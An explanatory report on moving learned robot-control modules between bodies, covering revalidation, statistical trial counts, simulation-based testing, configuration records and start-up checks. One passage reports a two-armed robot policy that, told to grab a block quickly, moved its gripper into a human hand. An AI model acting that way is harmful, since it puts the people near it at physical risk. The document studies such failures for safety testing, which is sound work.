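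The two-link arm from earlier shows why joint limits are worth analysing. Its links are each 40 centimetres long, so the elbow must bend by 136 degrees to bring the hand within 30 centimetres of the shoulder. If the new robot's elbow stops at 120 degrees, its hand can't come closer than 40 centimetres. A demonstration that brings the hand closer than that is impossible on the new robot, however well the policy has learned it. The survey *Physical AI* also notes that one arm may be unable to reach where another can. Software can find such a conflict before the robot moves and identify the joint responsible, whereas a learned policy might push the joint against its stop.

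Joint limits are only part of the problem. The KUKA could reach everywhere it had to but still took twice as long. A geometric check also doesn't show whether the motors are strong enough, whether the camera is straight or whether the object will slip. It would be most useful as a quick test before installing a learned policy, because a swap that fails it needs no further trials.

### Why legs are harder

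A policy can command different robot arms by hand position because something else holds each arm up. Legged robots have no equivalent shared command at the level of the joints. If a policy commands a foot to a certain place, whether the robot stays upright depends on its mass, its motor strength and what its other feet are doing.

One solution is to share only the higher-level command between robots. The BrainPack does this, so it can run a quadruped and a humanoid without containing the walking control for either. This division is sensible, but it means that most of what keeps the robot upright is already in the new body and isn't transferred.

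To walk with an unfamiliar body, a joint-level policy needs either a description of the body or a history of how it has responded. Zha and colleagues note that inferring the body from a long history is common in navigation and control research. A few clumsy movements at the start are usually tolerable for an arm, but a full-sized humanoid may fall before the policy has collected half a second of history. Operators would therefore want to support the robot during its first steps, with its feet still carrying weight, and keep people away.

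### Two robots of the same model

Even two robots of the same model aren't identical. If a shoulder sensor reads half a degree off, the hand of an arm 80 centimetres long will be about 7 millimetres out of place. That error would hardly matter when picking up an apple, but the arm would probably miss when fitting a plug into a socket. Gears also loosen with wear, so the same arm can stop matching earlier measurements of it.

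Cameras and relative positions correct some of these errors. A policy with a camera view of the gripper approaching an object can correct a constant error, and measuring position from first contact cancels an error in the base. An error in one joint doesn't cancel completely, because its effect on the hand changes as the arm moves. Bjelonic's group found reassuringly small differences between units of the legged robot ANYmal, but ETH Zurich looks after its robots, and a rental company's fleet might vary more.

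Testing on one robot can't reveal this variation, however many trials there are. If m robots share n trials equally, the uncertainty in the average success rate is roughly

√( p(1 − p)/n + s²/m )

where p is the success rate and s is how much the true rate varies from robot to robot. Take p = 94%, n = 50 and suppose that s is 5 percentage points. Fifty trials on one robot give an uncertainty of about 6 points, while ten trials on each of five robots give about 4. With a thousand trials on the one robot, the figure would still be just over 5, because nearly all of what remained would be the difference between that robot and the others. A developer who wants a result to hold for the whole model line should therefore borrow more robots before running more trials.

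## How much testing does a new combination of module and robot need?

Test results apply to an installed configuration, which is a particular module, with its software version and settings, on a particular body, with its payload and firmware. Testing several robots of one model extends the results across that model, but not to a heavier payload or another make of robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robot manipulation, asks which parts of the original safety claim remain valid when someone reuses a policy on a new platform.

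When a module moves to a different robot body, little of the evidence from physical tests remains valid, and replacing it takes many new trials. Showing that one combination fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Simulation can save about a quarter of the real trials needed to measure average performance, but it can't replace those 299 trials.

### What survives a change

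Kim and colleagues distinguish the transfer of capability from the transfer of safety. A policy moved to new hardware may still put objects in the right place but press harder than the force limit allows, or still avoid obstacles but leave no margin to recover from a mistake. The KUKA arm's extra force in the ultrasound trials was a mild example.

The review suggests that general caution, such as keeping away from people, may transfer more readily than physical limits. Engineers have to work out spatial limits again for the new robot's geometry, camera calibration, payload and tools. Claims about contact depend even more on the particular gripper, touch sensors and motors. This ordering is a sensible judgement rather than a measured result, and general caution can fail even on the original robot. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes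 a two-armed robot that was told to grab a red block quickly and moved its gripper into a human hand. This happened first in simulated video and then in a physical test with props.

Repeating some or all of the safety tests after a change is called revalidation. The table gives a starting point for five common changes.

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
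| Payload | Software checks, camera calibration | Stopping distance, balance, spare torque |
| Sensor or its bracket | Braking, joint limits, motor strength | Calibration, detection of people and obstacles, delay |
| Firmware | Mass, geometry | Joint response, delay, braking, emergency stop |
| Body | Checks of the software alone | Nearly every physical test, and the simulator's validation |
| Model weights | Direct measurements of the body | Every test of what the robot chooses to do |

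Kim and colleagues want developers to state when a change of robot, sensors, action format, dataset or policy calls for revalidation, but they leave defining those boundaries to future work. One workable rule is to repeat the affected tests if a change alters any software between the sensors and the motors, or takes a measured property outside the range already tested. Under this rule, a motor firmware update should trigger repeat tests even if it is listed as minor, while an extra 200 grams needn't if the robot has been tested with up to 5 kg in the same position. Kim and colleagues add that a failure detector calibrated on one robot may not be valid on another, so a module's own warning system needs checking too.

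### A staged acceptance test

An operator can revalidate in stages, so that cheap, harmless tests catch most mismatches before the robot moves freely near people. The criteria below would suit the wheeled robot from the stopping calculation, which drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes when an obstacle is 0.7 metres away.

| Stage | What happens | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Software replay | The module receives sensor recordings from the new body, and nothing moves | No late command, and none outside the body's limits, in an hour of recordings |
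| Simulated body | The real module controls a simulated robot | No collision across the full range of loads, speeds and delays |
| Restrained robot | The module drives the real robot on a tether, with its full weight on the floor | Wheels follow commands within a set tolerance, and the emergency stop works every time, even with the module unplugged |
| Reduced speed | The robot drives freely at up to 1 m/s | Measured delay and braking predict a safe stop at full speed |
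| Normal work | The robot does its job under supervision | The agreed number of trials without an unsafe event |

Replay is good at finding wrong units and missed deadlines, but the module's commands don't affect the next sensor reading, so errors can't build up as they do on a moving robot. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) compared policies' errors on recorded data with their scores on real robots. Larger errors should go with lower scores, and the correlation was −0.56 for the ordinary error measure and −0.74 for an improved one. Choosing a policy by the ordinary measure would have missed the best one by a wide margin. Failing replay is therefore a reason to reject a module, but passing is only a weak reason to accept it.

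Wiring the module to a simulated body tests it in a closed feedback loop with its real processing time. The ground test that nobody ran for Ariane 5 was of this kind. This stage will miss any mistake that the simulated body shares with the software.

At reduced speed, a pass-or-fail test isn't enough. The robot with the slow computer and weak brakes stops in 0.21 metres from 0.5 m/s and in 0.58 metres from 1 m/s, so it passes a 0.7-metre test at both speeds. But the two distances also reveal its delay t and braking a. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives

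d/v = t + v/(2a)

which is 0.42 seconds at the lower speed and 0.58 at the higher. The difference gives a = 1.5 m/s², and then t = 0.25 seconds. The formula now predicts a stopping distance of 1.13 metres at full speed, and the tester can fail the robot without ever driving it that fast. Real measurements scatter, so this needs several stops at each speed.

Before testing normal work, the testers have to decide what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues distinguish safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. If a robot finishes its job after nearly hitting someone, that is an unsafe success, and an acceptance test should count it against the robot. The review cites one method for robot arms that marks a trial as failed if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps, even if the arm would have finished the task. If a robot fails any stage, the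 team should fix the problem, return to the earliest stage that the fix affects, and restart the count of clean trials.

### Where 299 comes from

If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

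or 299 trials. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to plan for that from the start and run 473.

Good robots can also fail the test. A robot that fails once in 200 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testing can stop at the first failure, so bad robots usually need few trials. One that fails a tenth of the time will take ten trials on average to fail.

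A 1% failure rate is also a modest standard, because a robot that meets people a hundred times a day would fail about once a day. The SIL 2 grade that Brain Corp claims for its safety functions allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot, so the evidence for such a claim has to come mainly from engineering analysis of the brakes and stop circuits.

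Researchers normally run far fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 40. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, a number it says was chosen "by fiat rather than derivation". Fifty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 5.8%, and twenty rule out only those above 14%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. These numbers are reasonable for deciding which policy is better, which is the purpose of most of this research.

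An operator may also want to know whether a module performs worse on its new robot than on its old one. Trials for this comparison can stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results and needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. It reached an answer sooner when testers scored partial progress. The test doesn't similarly reduce the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare, because that still takes 299 trials without a failure.

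### When testers can pool results

Four modules, six bodies and three payloads make 72 combinations, which would need 21,528 trials at 299 each. If a trial takes five minutes including the reset, one team would need about 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks. Even then, if every combination had a true failure rate of 1%, three or four of the 72 would probably get through all 299 trials without a failure by luck. To be 95% confident that all 72 have failure rates below 1%, the team would need 724 trials without a failure for each combination, or 52,128 in total.

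Pooling means adding up trials from different combinations as if they all came from one. Suppose the team runs five trials of each of 72 combinations and sees no failures. If all the combinations fail at the same rate, these 360 clean trials show that the rate is below 1%. But a combination that fails a third of the time has a 13% chance of passing all five of its trials. If the other 71 never failed, the average failure rate would be only about 0.5%, so the pooled claim would be true of the fleet as a whole but would greatly understate the risk to anyone near the robot that fails.

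Some pooling is still justified. Braking depends on the body and payload but hardly on the module, as long as every module sends the same stop command. The team can therefore measure braking for 18 pairings of body and payload instead of all 72 combinations. If engineers can show that one payload is the worst for every body and module, they can test only that one, which leaves 24 combinations and 7,176 trials. The worst payload may not be the heaviest, as the Lite3's off-centre load showed.

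Pooling trials of one module across different bodies is much harder to justify. It assumes that the module works equally well on every body, which is what the test is meant to check. Finding no significant difference between two bodies doesn't show that the module works equally well on both, as the ultrasound results for the radial artery showed. Statisticians can instead pool partially, using a model that gives each combination its own failure rate but assumes that the rates cluster around an average. This works well for ordinary variation, but when data are scarce, the model will pull the estimate for an unusually bad combination towards the average.

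Independence can fail within a single combination, too. Ten runs in the same corridor under the same lighting provide less information than one run in each of ten corridors. If m trials share a setting and their results have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With ten trials per setting and r = 0.2, 299 trials are worth about 107.

### Using simulation to save real trials

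The obvious way to save real trials is to simulate most of them and correct the result for the simulator's errors. To do that, testers run some trials both ways, with the same policy, starting position and scoring. Let Y be the score of a real trial and f the score of its simulated counterpart. The estimate of average real performance adds the average real-minus-simulated difference from n pairs to the average of N further simulated runs:

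μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose that in 50 pairs of real and simulated runs, the real robot succeeds 40 times and the simulated one 43 times, so the real success rate is 6 percentage points lower. If 5,000 more simulated runs have a success rate of 84%, the estimated real success rate is 78%.

The variance of this estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. Suppose the two versions disagreed in five of the 50 pairs. The standard error is then 4.4 percentage points instead of 5.7, as if the team had run 82 real trials and not 50.

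If the simulator is often wrong about individual trials, Var(Y − f) can exceed Var(Y), and the correction makes the estimate worse. When real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation ρ between them has to be above 0.5 before simulation helps. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this threshold by multiplying the simulated scores by a coefficient. With the best coefficient, the variance is

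(1/n) (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)) Var(Y)

so any correlation helps a little. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.6 cuts the variance by 36% and one of 0.9 cuts it by 81%. In practice, testers have to estimate the correlation. If they measure 0.6 from 50 pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.75.

The method also requires that the pairs and the extra simulated runs come from the same population of situations, that the trials are independent, and that nobody has tuned the simulator on the pairs used for the correction.

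Badithela and colleagues tested a version called SureSim on a real Franka arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and matched the robot, cameras and table in simulation. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials. They gave partial credit, with half marks for a successful grasp.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
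|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings are smaller than the variances alone would suggest, probably because SureSim uses cautious intervals that stay valid with few trials.

The experiment also shows how easily the requirement of a single population can fail. The extra simulated objects came from a public library, and π0 averaged 0.77 on them, compared with 0.82 on the simulated versions of the real objects. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78 for a robot that averaged 0.83 on the real ones. The library objects were probably a little harder, in which case the estimate describes performance on a mixture of objects that the robot never handled.

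Luo's group saved much more with a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For estimating how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, 138 pairs of real and simulated samples were as good as 807 real samples. The correlation was 0.995, but close agreement was likely because the simulator replayed the same scenes with the same driving policy. The group also tested a four-legged robot, the closest of these examples to a walking robot with a new module. For how well it followed speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation saved nothing. The group then trained a network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues say that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this appears to leave out the 50 pairs used for training. The published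 variances suggest a gain of about 6%.

None of this reduces the number of real trials needed below 299. A robot's real failure rate can't exceed its simulated failure rate plus the rate at which it fails in reality when the simulator shows success. Extra simulated runs can measure the simulated failure rate as precisely as needed, but only real trials can reveal the failures that the simulator misses. To show that these occur in fewer than 1% of situations, the team needs 299 paired real and simulated trials without one. In SureSim's results, too, the saving disappeared when the robot nearly always succeeded, as a robot should before anyone considers it safe. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and may miss safety-critical failures.

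### Testing policies in learned world models

Building a physics simulation that matches the real robot and scene takes a lot of work. SIMPLER (2024) built one for robot arms by measuring the robots and editing images to look like the real scenes, and according to Badithela and colleagues, its rankings of policies matched those from real robots. A newer approach uses a learned world model, a network that takes a picture of the scene and the robot's commands and generates video of what happens next. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested this approach and found that the model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but had trouble with objects the arm touched.

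Google DeepMind's Veo study is the largest test, with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. Veo ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and in one generated video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Other world models overestimate how well a robot will perform, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, although that comparison had only five real trials per task and policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation than on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to invented successes, in which the video shows the robot completing a task after a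 failed grasp. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the developers checked it against a physics simulator, not a real robot.

Researchers usually judge these models by how well predicted success rates correlate with real ones across several policies. The correlation was 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026) and 0.983 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 90 sessions each. For the 0.983 result, the model received the policy's full sequence of actions for each session. Those actions probably came from the real runs, in which case the robot had already done the trials that the model was supposed to replace. Generating video in fewer steps is faster but can change how a model ranks policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two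 policies when they used only two steps.

A world model's results can correlate highly with real results across policies without reducing the number of real trials needed. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, both in reality and in the model, but the model is no better than chance at predicting which individual runs fail. The correlation across the two policies is perfect, but the formula uses the correlation across paired trials of a single policy, which is zero. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring this paired correlation for world models, which would be more useful to a tester than another ranking of policies.

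### Why a simulator's credibility stays with one body

Two engineering standards help testers decide how far to trust a simulator. NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations, rates a simulation on several factors, including verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match the real system), the origin of its input data and its history of use. ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for medical devices, starts with the decision that the simulation will support. The more that decision depends on the simulation, and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the stronger the evidence for the simulation has to be.

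The team has to decide whether the wheeled robot can drive at 1.5 m/s and brake at 0.7 metres. If simulation is to replace most of the physical stops, the team should first set an acceptable error, perhaps 5 centimetres, then measure real stops at several speeds and loads and compare them with the simulator's predictions. If the errors are within that limit, the team can trust the simulator to predict that robot's stopping distance within the tested range of speeds and loads, but the comparison doesn't show whether the simulator can predict tipping.

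If the module then moves to the robot with the slow computer and weak brakes, the verification still holds because the equations are the same. But the simulator still uses the old robot's delay and braking, so it predicts a stop in 0.53 metres when the new robot needs 1.13. The error is 60 centimetres, twelve times the limit. The simulator's long history of use and excellent record can make this worse if people take them as evidence about the new robot.

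World models have the same limitation, although it's harder to see. DeepMind adapted Veo with data from the robots it was testing, so the model learned how those arms respond to a command. If someone used it to test the policy on a slower arm, the video would probably show the original arm's response. The developers would have to collect data from the slower arm to correct this, because they couldn't just enter a new braking figure.

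A simulator that is credible for one set of tests may not be credible for another, even on the same body. Badithela's group used one simulator, one arm and one policy for both π0 experiments, and the correlation between simulated and real results went from 0.59 to −0.05 when they left out the hardest starting position. Showing that a simulator tracks a new body as well as the old one would also take a lot of testing, since *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. For stopping distance, it takes much less work to measure the new robot's delay and braking, enter them in the simulator, and compare its predictions with a new set of real stops.

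## How can one know exactly which module, settings and hardware are running together?

Test results are useful only if the robot has the same installed configuration that the testers used. After a year of repairs, updates and swaps, an operator may not be able to tell whether it does. Configuration management is the discipline of keeping track of this. ISO's *Quality management* (2017), the guidelines numbered ISO 10007, divides it into planning and four activities: identification, change control, status accounting and audit. SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements For Defense Contracts* shows that the American standard EIA-649 uses nearly the same division.

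### The four activities, for a module that moves

Identification means deciding which parts to track and recording their approved state. ISO calls this record a configuration baseline, meaning approved information that fixes a product's characteristics at one point in time and serves as the reference from then on. An ordinary robot can have one baseline, but a removable module and the robot body each need their own. Each pairing of the two also needs a baseline, because the physical test results apply to that specific pairing.

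Change control means somebody evaluates and approves a change before it happens. This is awkward when different companies make the module and the robot. The module's developer may approve an update without knowing which robots will run it, and the robot's maker may revise the motor firmware without knowing that the module exists. Often only the operator knows about both, and the operator probably has the least technical information of the three.

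Status accounting means recording what is installed where and which approved changes have yet to be made. The records should be searchable both by robot body and by software version. If a developer finds a fault in version 4.2.1 of its software, the operator needs a list of every robot body that has run it, including any since sold.

An audit compares the records with the actual machines. In a large fleet where 10% of the records are wrong, inspecting ten robots at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one bad record, and inspecting 29 has a 95% chance. But an audit can't show that the approved configuration was good. For example, the inertial units that failed on Ariane 5's first flight matched their specification, which left out the rocket's trajectory.

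### A record for one installed configuration

Here is an invented record for a four-legged inspection robot. The robot's cameras and laser scanner are all on its body, so remounting the module doesn't disturb them.

| Item | Approved entry |
|---|---|
| Module | Serial AM-118 |
| Policy weights | SHA-256 hash beginning 9f3c71ae |
| Module software and settings | Version 4.2.1, settings hash beginning 52d0e6b4 |
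| Body | Serial Q7-0093 |
| Robot description file | Revision 12, hash beginning b81e40c7 |
| Motor firmware | 3.1.0 |
| Controller gains | K_p 60, K_d 2 |
| Front camera | Serial C-5521, calibrated 3 June, valid for 90 days |
| Laser scanner | Serial L-2087 |
| Payload | 2.5 kg including the module, on the robot's midline |
| Total mass | 17.5 kg |
| Test report | TR-231: dry indoor floors, up to 1 m/s |

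A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A SHA-256 hash is always 256 bits long, and changing a single weight in the policy produces a completely different hash. This makes a hash more reliable than a version number, which a developer can forget to change. However, a hash doesn't show how much two files differ, so the record needs both the hash and the version number. Developers often convert a policy to run faster on a particular processor, sometimes with less precise arithmetic, so the hash should come from the converted file that the module runs.

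The operator can also combine all the entries that a computer can read exactly into one fingerprint:

C = H( h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h_k )

where H is the hash function, h₁ to h_k are the entries, and ‖ means joining them end to end. If the testers print C on their report, anyone can later check whether the report covers the robot's present software, settings and parts. When C doesn't match, the separate entries show what has changed.

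A policy that runs on someone else's server, as OpenMind's OM1 allows, doesn't fit this scheme, because the operator can't hash weights that never reach the robot. The record can include the model name and version that the provider reports, but the operator can't verify either. A cautious operator would therefore let such a model make only decisions that a local safety limit covers.

### A swap that ends in a refusal

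Suppose body Q7-0093 goes to a workshop in July for a new knee motor, and module AM-118 is used on another robot for the summer. On 14 September, a technician bolts the module back onto its old body and switches it on. The robot lies on the floor with its motors disabled.

The module reads the body's serial number, Q7-0093, and finds the approved record for this pairing, which is the one above. It then compares each entry with what the body reports. The weights, settings, description file, gains and sensor serial numbers all match. The motor firmware doesn't, because the workshop installed version 3.2.0 and the record lists 3.1.0. The camera's calibration also expired on 1 September. The module therefore doesn't request motor power, and its screen lists both faults.

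The technician could reinstall firmware 3.1.0, if it supports the new motor, or keep 3.2.0 and have the affected tests repeated. The camera needs a new calibration either way. A reviewer then approves a revised record, and the next start-up check passes. The record should also list the serial numbers of major parts inside the body. This record does not, so the check would have missed the repair if the workshop had kept the old firmware.

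Such a check has to run before the robot stands up, because cutting motor power mid-stride would make it fall. The error message should identify the fault and explain what to do about it, which the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" didn't. The robot's body should also run its own check and withhold motor power from any module that isn't on its approved list, because otherwise the only check would run on the module that has just been swapped in.

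### What the check can't detect

The start-up check compares records with electronic reports, so it misses anything that neither contains. A gearbox has the same serial number after three years of wear, and if someone straps a battery to the robot without recording it, no entry changes. The check also misses errors that appear in both sources, such as when an engineer copies the wrong gain into the record and the controller.

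A few minutes of physical testing can find many of these mismatches.

| Mismatch | Brief test |
|---|---|
| Worn gears | Push and pull each foot while the motors hold still, and measure the play |
| Undeclared payload | Stand the robot with each foot on a scale |
| Wrong gains | Measure how far the joints sag under load, then do a quick squat |
| Camera knocked since its calibration | Locate a printed marker at a known position 3 metres away |
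| Wrong joint offset | Set the joint against an alignment pin and read its angle |

The scales give both the weight and its position. Say the robot's left and right feet are 30 centimetres apart, and the scales read 10.5 kg on the left and 9 kg on the right. The total is 19.5 kg, 2 kg more than the record. The centre of mass is

15 × (10.5 − 9) / 19.5 ≈ 1.2 cm

to the left of the midline. The recorded 17.5 kg was balanced, so the extra 2 kg must sit about 11 centimetres to the left. A side load only slightly heavier made the Lite3 veer off course.

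Sag reveals the stiffness gain. When a joint holds a load without moving, the controller's torque has to equal the load's, so

q* − q = τ_load / K_p

With a load of 12 newton-metres and a K_p of 60, the joint sags by 0.20 radians. With K_p set to 85, it sags by 0.14 radians. The damping gain K_d has no effect on a joint at rest, so checking it requires the robot to move. The technician can have the robot squat and compare the movement with a recording from the acceptance test.

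Physical measurements vary between runs, unlike hashes, so a physical test can fail a healthy robot. If each of four tests does this 1% of the time, about 4% of start-ups will end in a false alarm. A fleet of 50 robots that each start once a day would have about two false alarms a day, and staff will soon want to bypass the check. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but let through more real faults. One compromise is to run the electronic comparison at every start-up and the physical tests only after a swap, a repair or a hard fall, though neither replaces full testing.

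### When the wrong file, or no file, reached the machine

On 21 December 2024, a drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, went wrong because of missing and incorrect settings. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. The crew had checked that the software matched on all the show computers. When about five drones wouldn't accept the launch data, the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and then restarted the entire fleet. All but two drones then showed green, so the crew removed those two and started the countdown.

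Nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the drones' final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, collided and began to fall, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The operator, Sky Elements, later found that the show's position was 7 degrees out, which brought the boundary fence too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The fence was also set to 5 metres rather than the company's standard 1 metre.

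The green status presumably meant that each drone was working and connected, which was true. A start-up check that required the hash of the approved launch file would have stopped the countdown, and one that compared the fence setting with the company standard would have caught an incorrect setting. Sky Elements instead proposed more time on site, a senior pilot on call to verify the steps, and more training. Those measures should help, but they still rely on people getting every step right shortly before a show. The NTSB findings are preliminary, so other causes may emerge.

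An earlier accident probably involved missing calibration data. In May 2015, three of the four engines on an Airbus A400M transport aircraft stopped responding properly to the controls, and it crashed near Seville, killing four of the six people on board. Press reports at the time said someone had accidentally erased calibration data from those engines' computers while installing software. If so, the computers started without data they needed to run the engines safely, and a check for the files could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

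### Software identification numbers for vehicles

Carmakers already have to keep records of this kind. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of UN Regulation 156, covers cars, lorries, trailers and tractors that accept software updates, but not robots. It centres on the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), which identifies the software that matters to a vehicle's approval under another regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so its software has an R79SWIN, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains.

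For each software identification number (RXSWIN), the manufacturer keeps a register of the relevant software before and after every update, including version numbers and data, such as hashes, for detecting alterations. An inspector can read either the RXSWIN or the software versions through the vehicle's diagnostic socket. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer has to check that it is compatible with each target vehicle's last known software and hardware, and consider whether old test results still cover the vehicle. A wireless update that requires someone to recalibrate a sensor can go ahead only with a qualified person present or in control. If an update fails, the vehicle has to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

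Most of this would suit robots well, but two features would need changing for removable modules. First, UNECE requires a new RXSWIN only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval, so two vehicles with the same number can run slightly different software. That is sensible for approving a type of car, but a robot operator needs the exact version. Second, the "last known" configuration may be out of date. A carmaker's records are usually fairly accurate because owners rarely replace a car's control computers. If an operator moves a module between robots every week, last month's record may describe a different machine, so the robot has to report its configuration at the time of the update.

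The vehicle rules are still changing. The amendments in the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) are binding from 4 June 2026. Regulators are also working on adding software identification to the separate regulations for brakes, steering and other systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) reports that OICA, the carmakers' international association, doubted in February 2026 that this would add much and warned of circular references between the regulations. OICA's objection is about where to put the rules, and doesn't weaken the case for being able to read a machine's software version.

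### Bills of materials and compatibility lists

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, including outside libraries. If somebody finds a fault in a library that processes laser scans, an operator can search the lists for every affected module. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have both expanded to cover machine-learning models, with entries for details such as a model's training data and intended use. For a robot policy, a developer should also include the simulator version, the robot description file and the ranges used in domain randomisation. An installer could then see that a policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg is about to be used with a 5 kg payload.

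A module's bill of materials describes only the module. It can't contain the robot body's joint offsets or the date of the last camera calibration, so it is one part of the record for an installed configuration.

Robot companies' compatibility lists address the pairing, but usually in less detail. OpenMind's list for the BrainPack is organized by robot model, so two Go2s with different motor firmware and payloads would match the same entry. A better list would give the firmware versions, gains and payloads the company tested, along with the date. Brain Corp's robots already log their firmware versions, so a company with a connected fleet could probably produce much of this list from its own data.

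### Proving that a module is genuine

A hash shows that a file matches the record, but anyone who can alter both the file and the record can make them agree. Digital signatures prevent this. The developer uses a private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. The reviewer should also sign the record, or someone could alter the payload entry or the calibration date.

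Hardware needs a different method because a counterfeiter can copy a serial number from a label. The manufacturer can build a security chip into the module, with a private key that is very hard to extract. At start-up, the body sends the module a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the body checks the signature. A counterfeiter can't produce the right signature from a copied serial number or a recording of an earlier reply. The module can check the body's identity in the same way.

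A valid signature proves who approved the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software suits the robot's body. Ariane 5's inertial software, for example, was genuine and unaltered but didn't suit the rocket. An old version with a known fault also has a valid signature, so the start-up check still has to compare the version with the record.

Signing also gives the holder of the key a lot of control. If the developer goes out of business, nobody may be able to approve a software repair. If it refuses to sign for independent workshops, owners may turn off the check to keep their robots working. UNECE requires vehicle manufacturers to protect updates and identification numbers against tampering, and lets them choose the method. Before paying for a removable module, a buyer should find out who can sign a new configuration and what happens to the keys if the developer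 closes.

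## Can a standard interface or a safety layer make modules interchangeable?

A signed record can prove that a module and a body are an approved pair, but somebody still has to test each new pair before approving it. Engineers hope to reduce that testing with a standard interface or a safety layer. With a standard interface, every body accepts the same commands, so any module can drive it. With a safety layer, the body refuses dangerous commands, so it matters less which module sends them. The US Air Force's experience suggests that a standard interface makes modules easier to connect. But the pair's safety still depends on physical facts about the body, and a safety layer built on incorrect facts can let the robot crash.

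### The Air Force's interface

The most ambitious trial of a standard interface is the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Its aircraft include the YFQ-42A, one of which crashed in April 2026 because of an autopilot error, and a rival jet, the YFQ-44A, from the defence company Anduril. The Air Force owns the standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), and companies that write mission software for the programme must build to it. According to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026), the aim is to avoid dependence on a single vendor by separating mission software from particular aircraft.

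According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, the interface separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Flight autonomy makes the aircraft take off, follow a path and land. Mission autonomy receives a basic instruction from a pilot in a crewed fighter and determines how to carry it out, for instance by flying around a no-fly zone. The BrainPack divides the work at about the same level.

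In February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under Sidekick, the mission software from Collins Aerospace. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that an operator switched Sidekick on from a ground console and sent it commands. Later that month, Anduril announced that a YFQ-44A had used two companies' software on one flight. The aircraft flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which repeated the tests before the aircraft landed.

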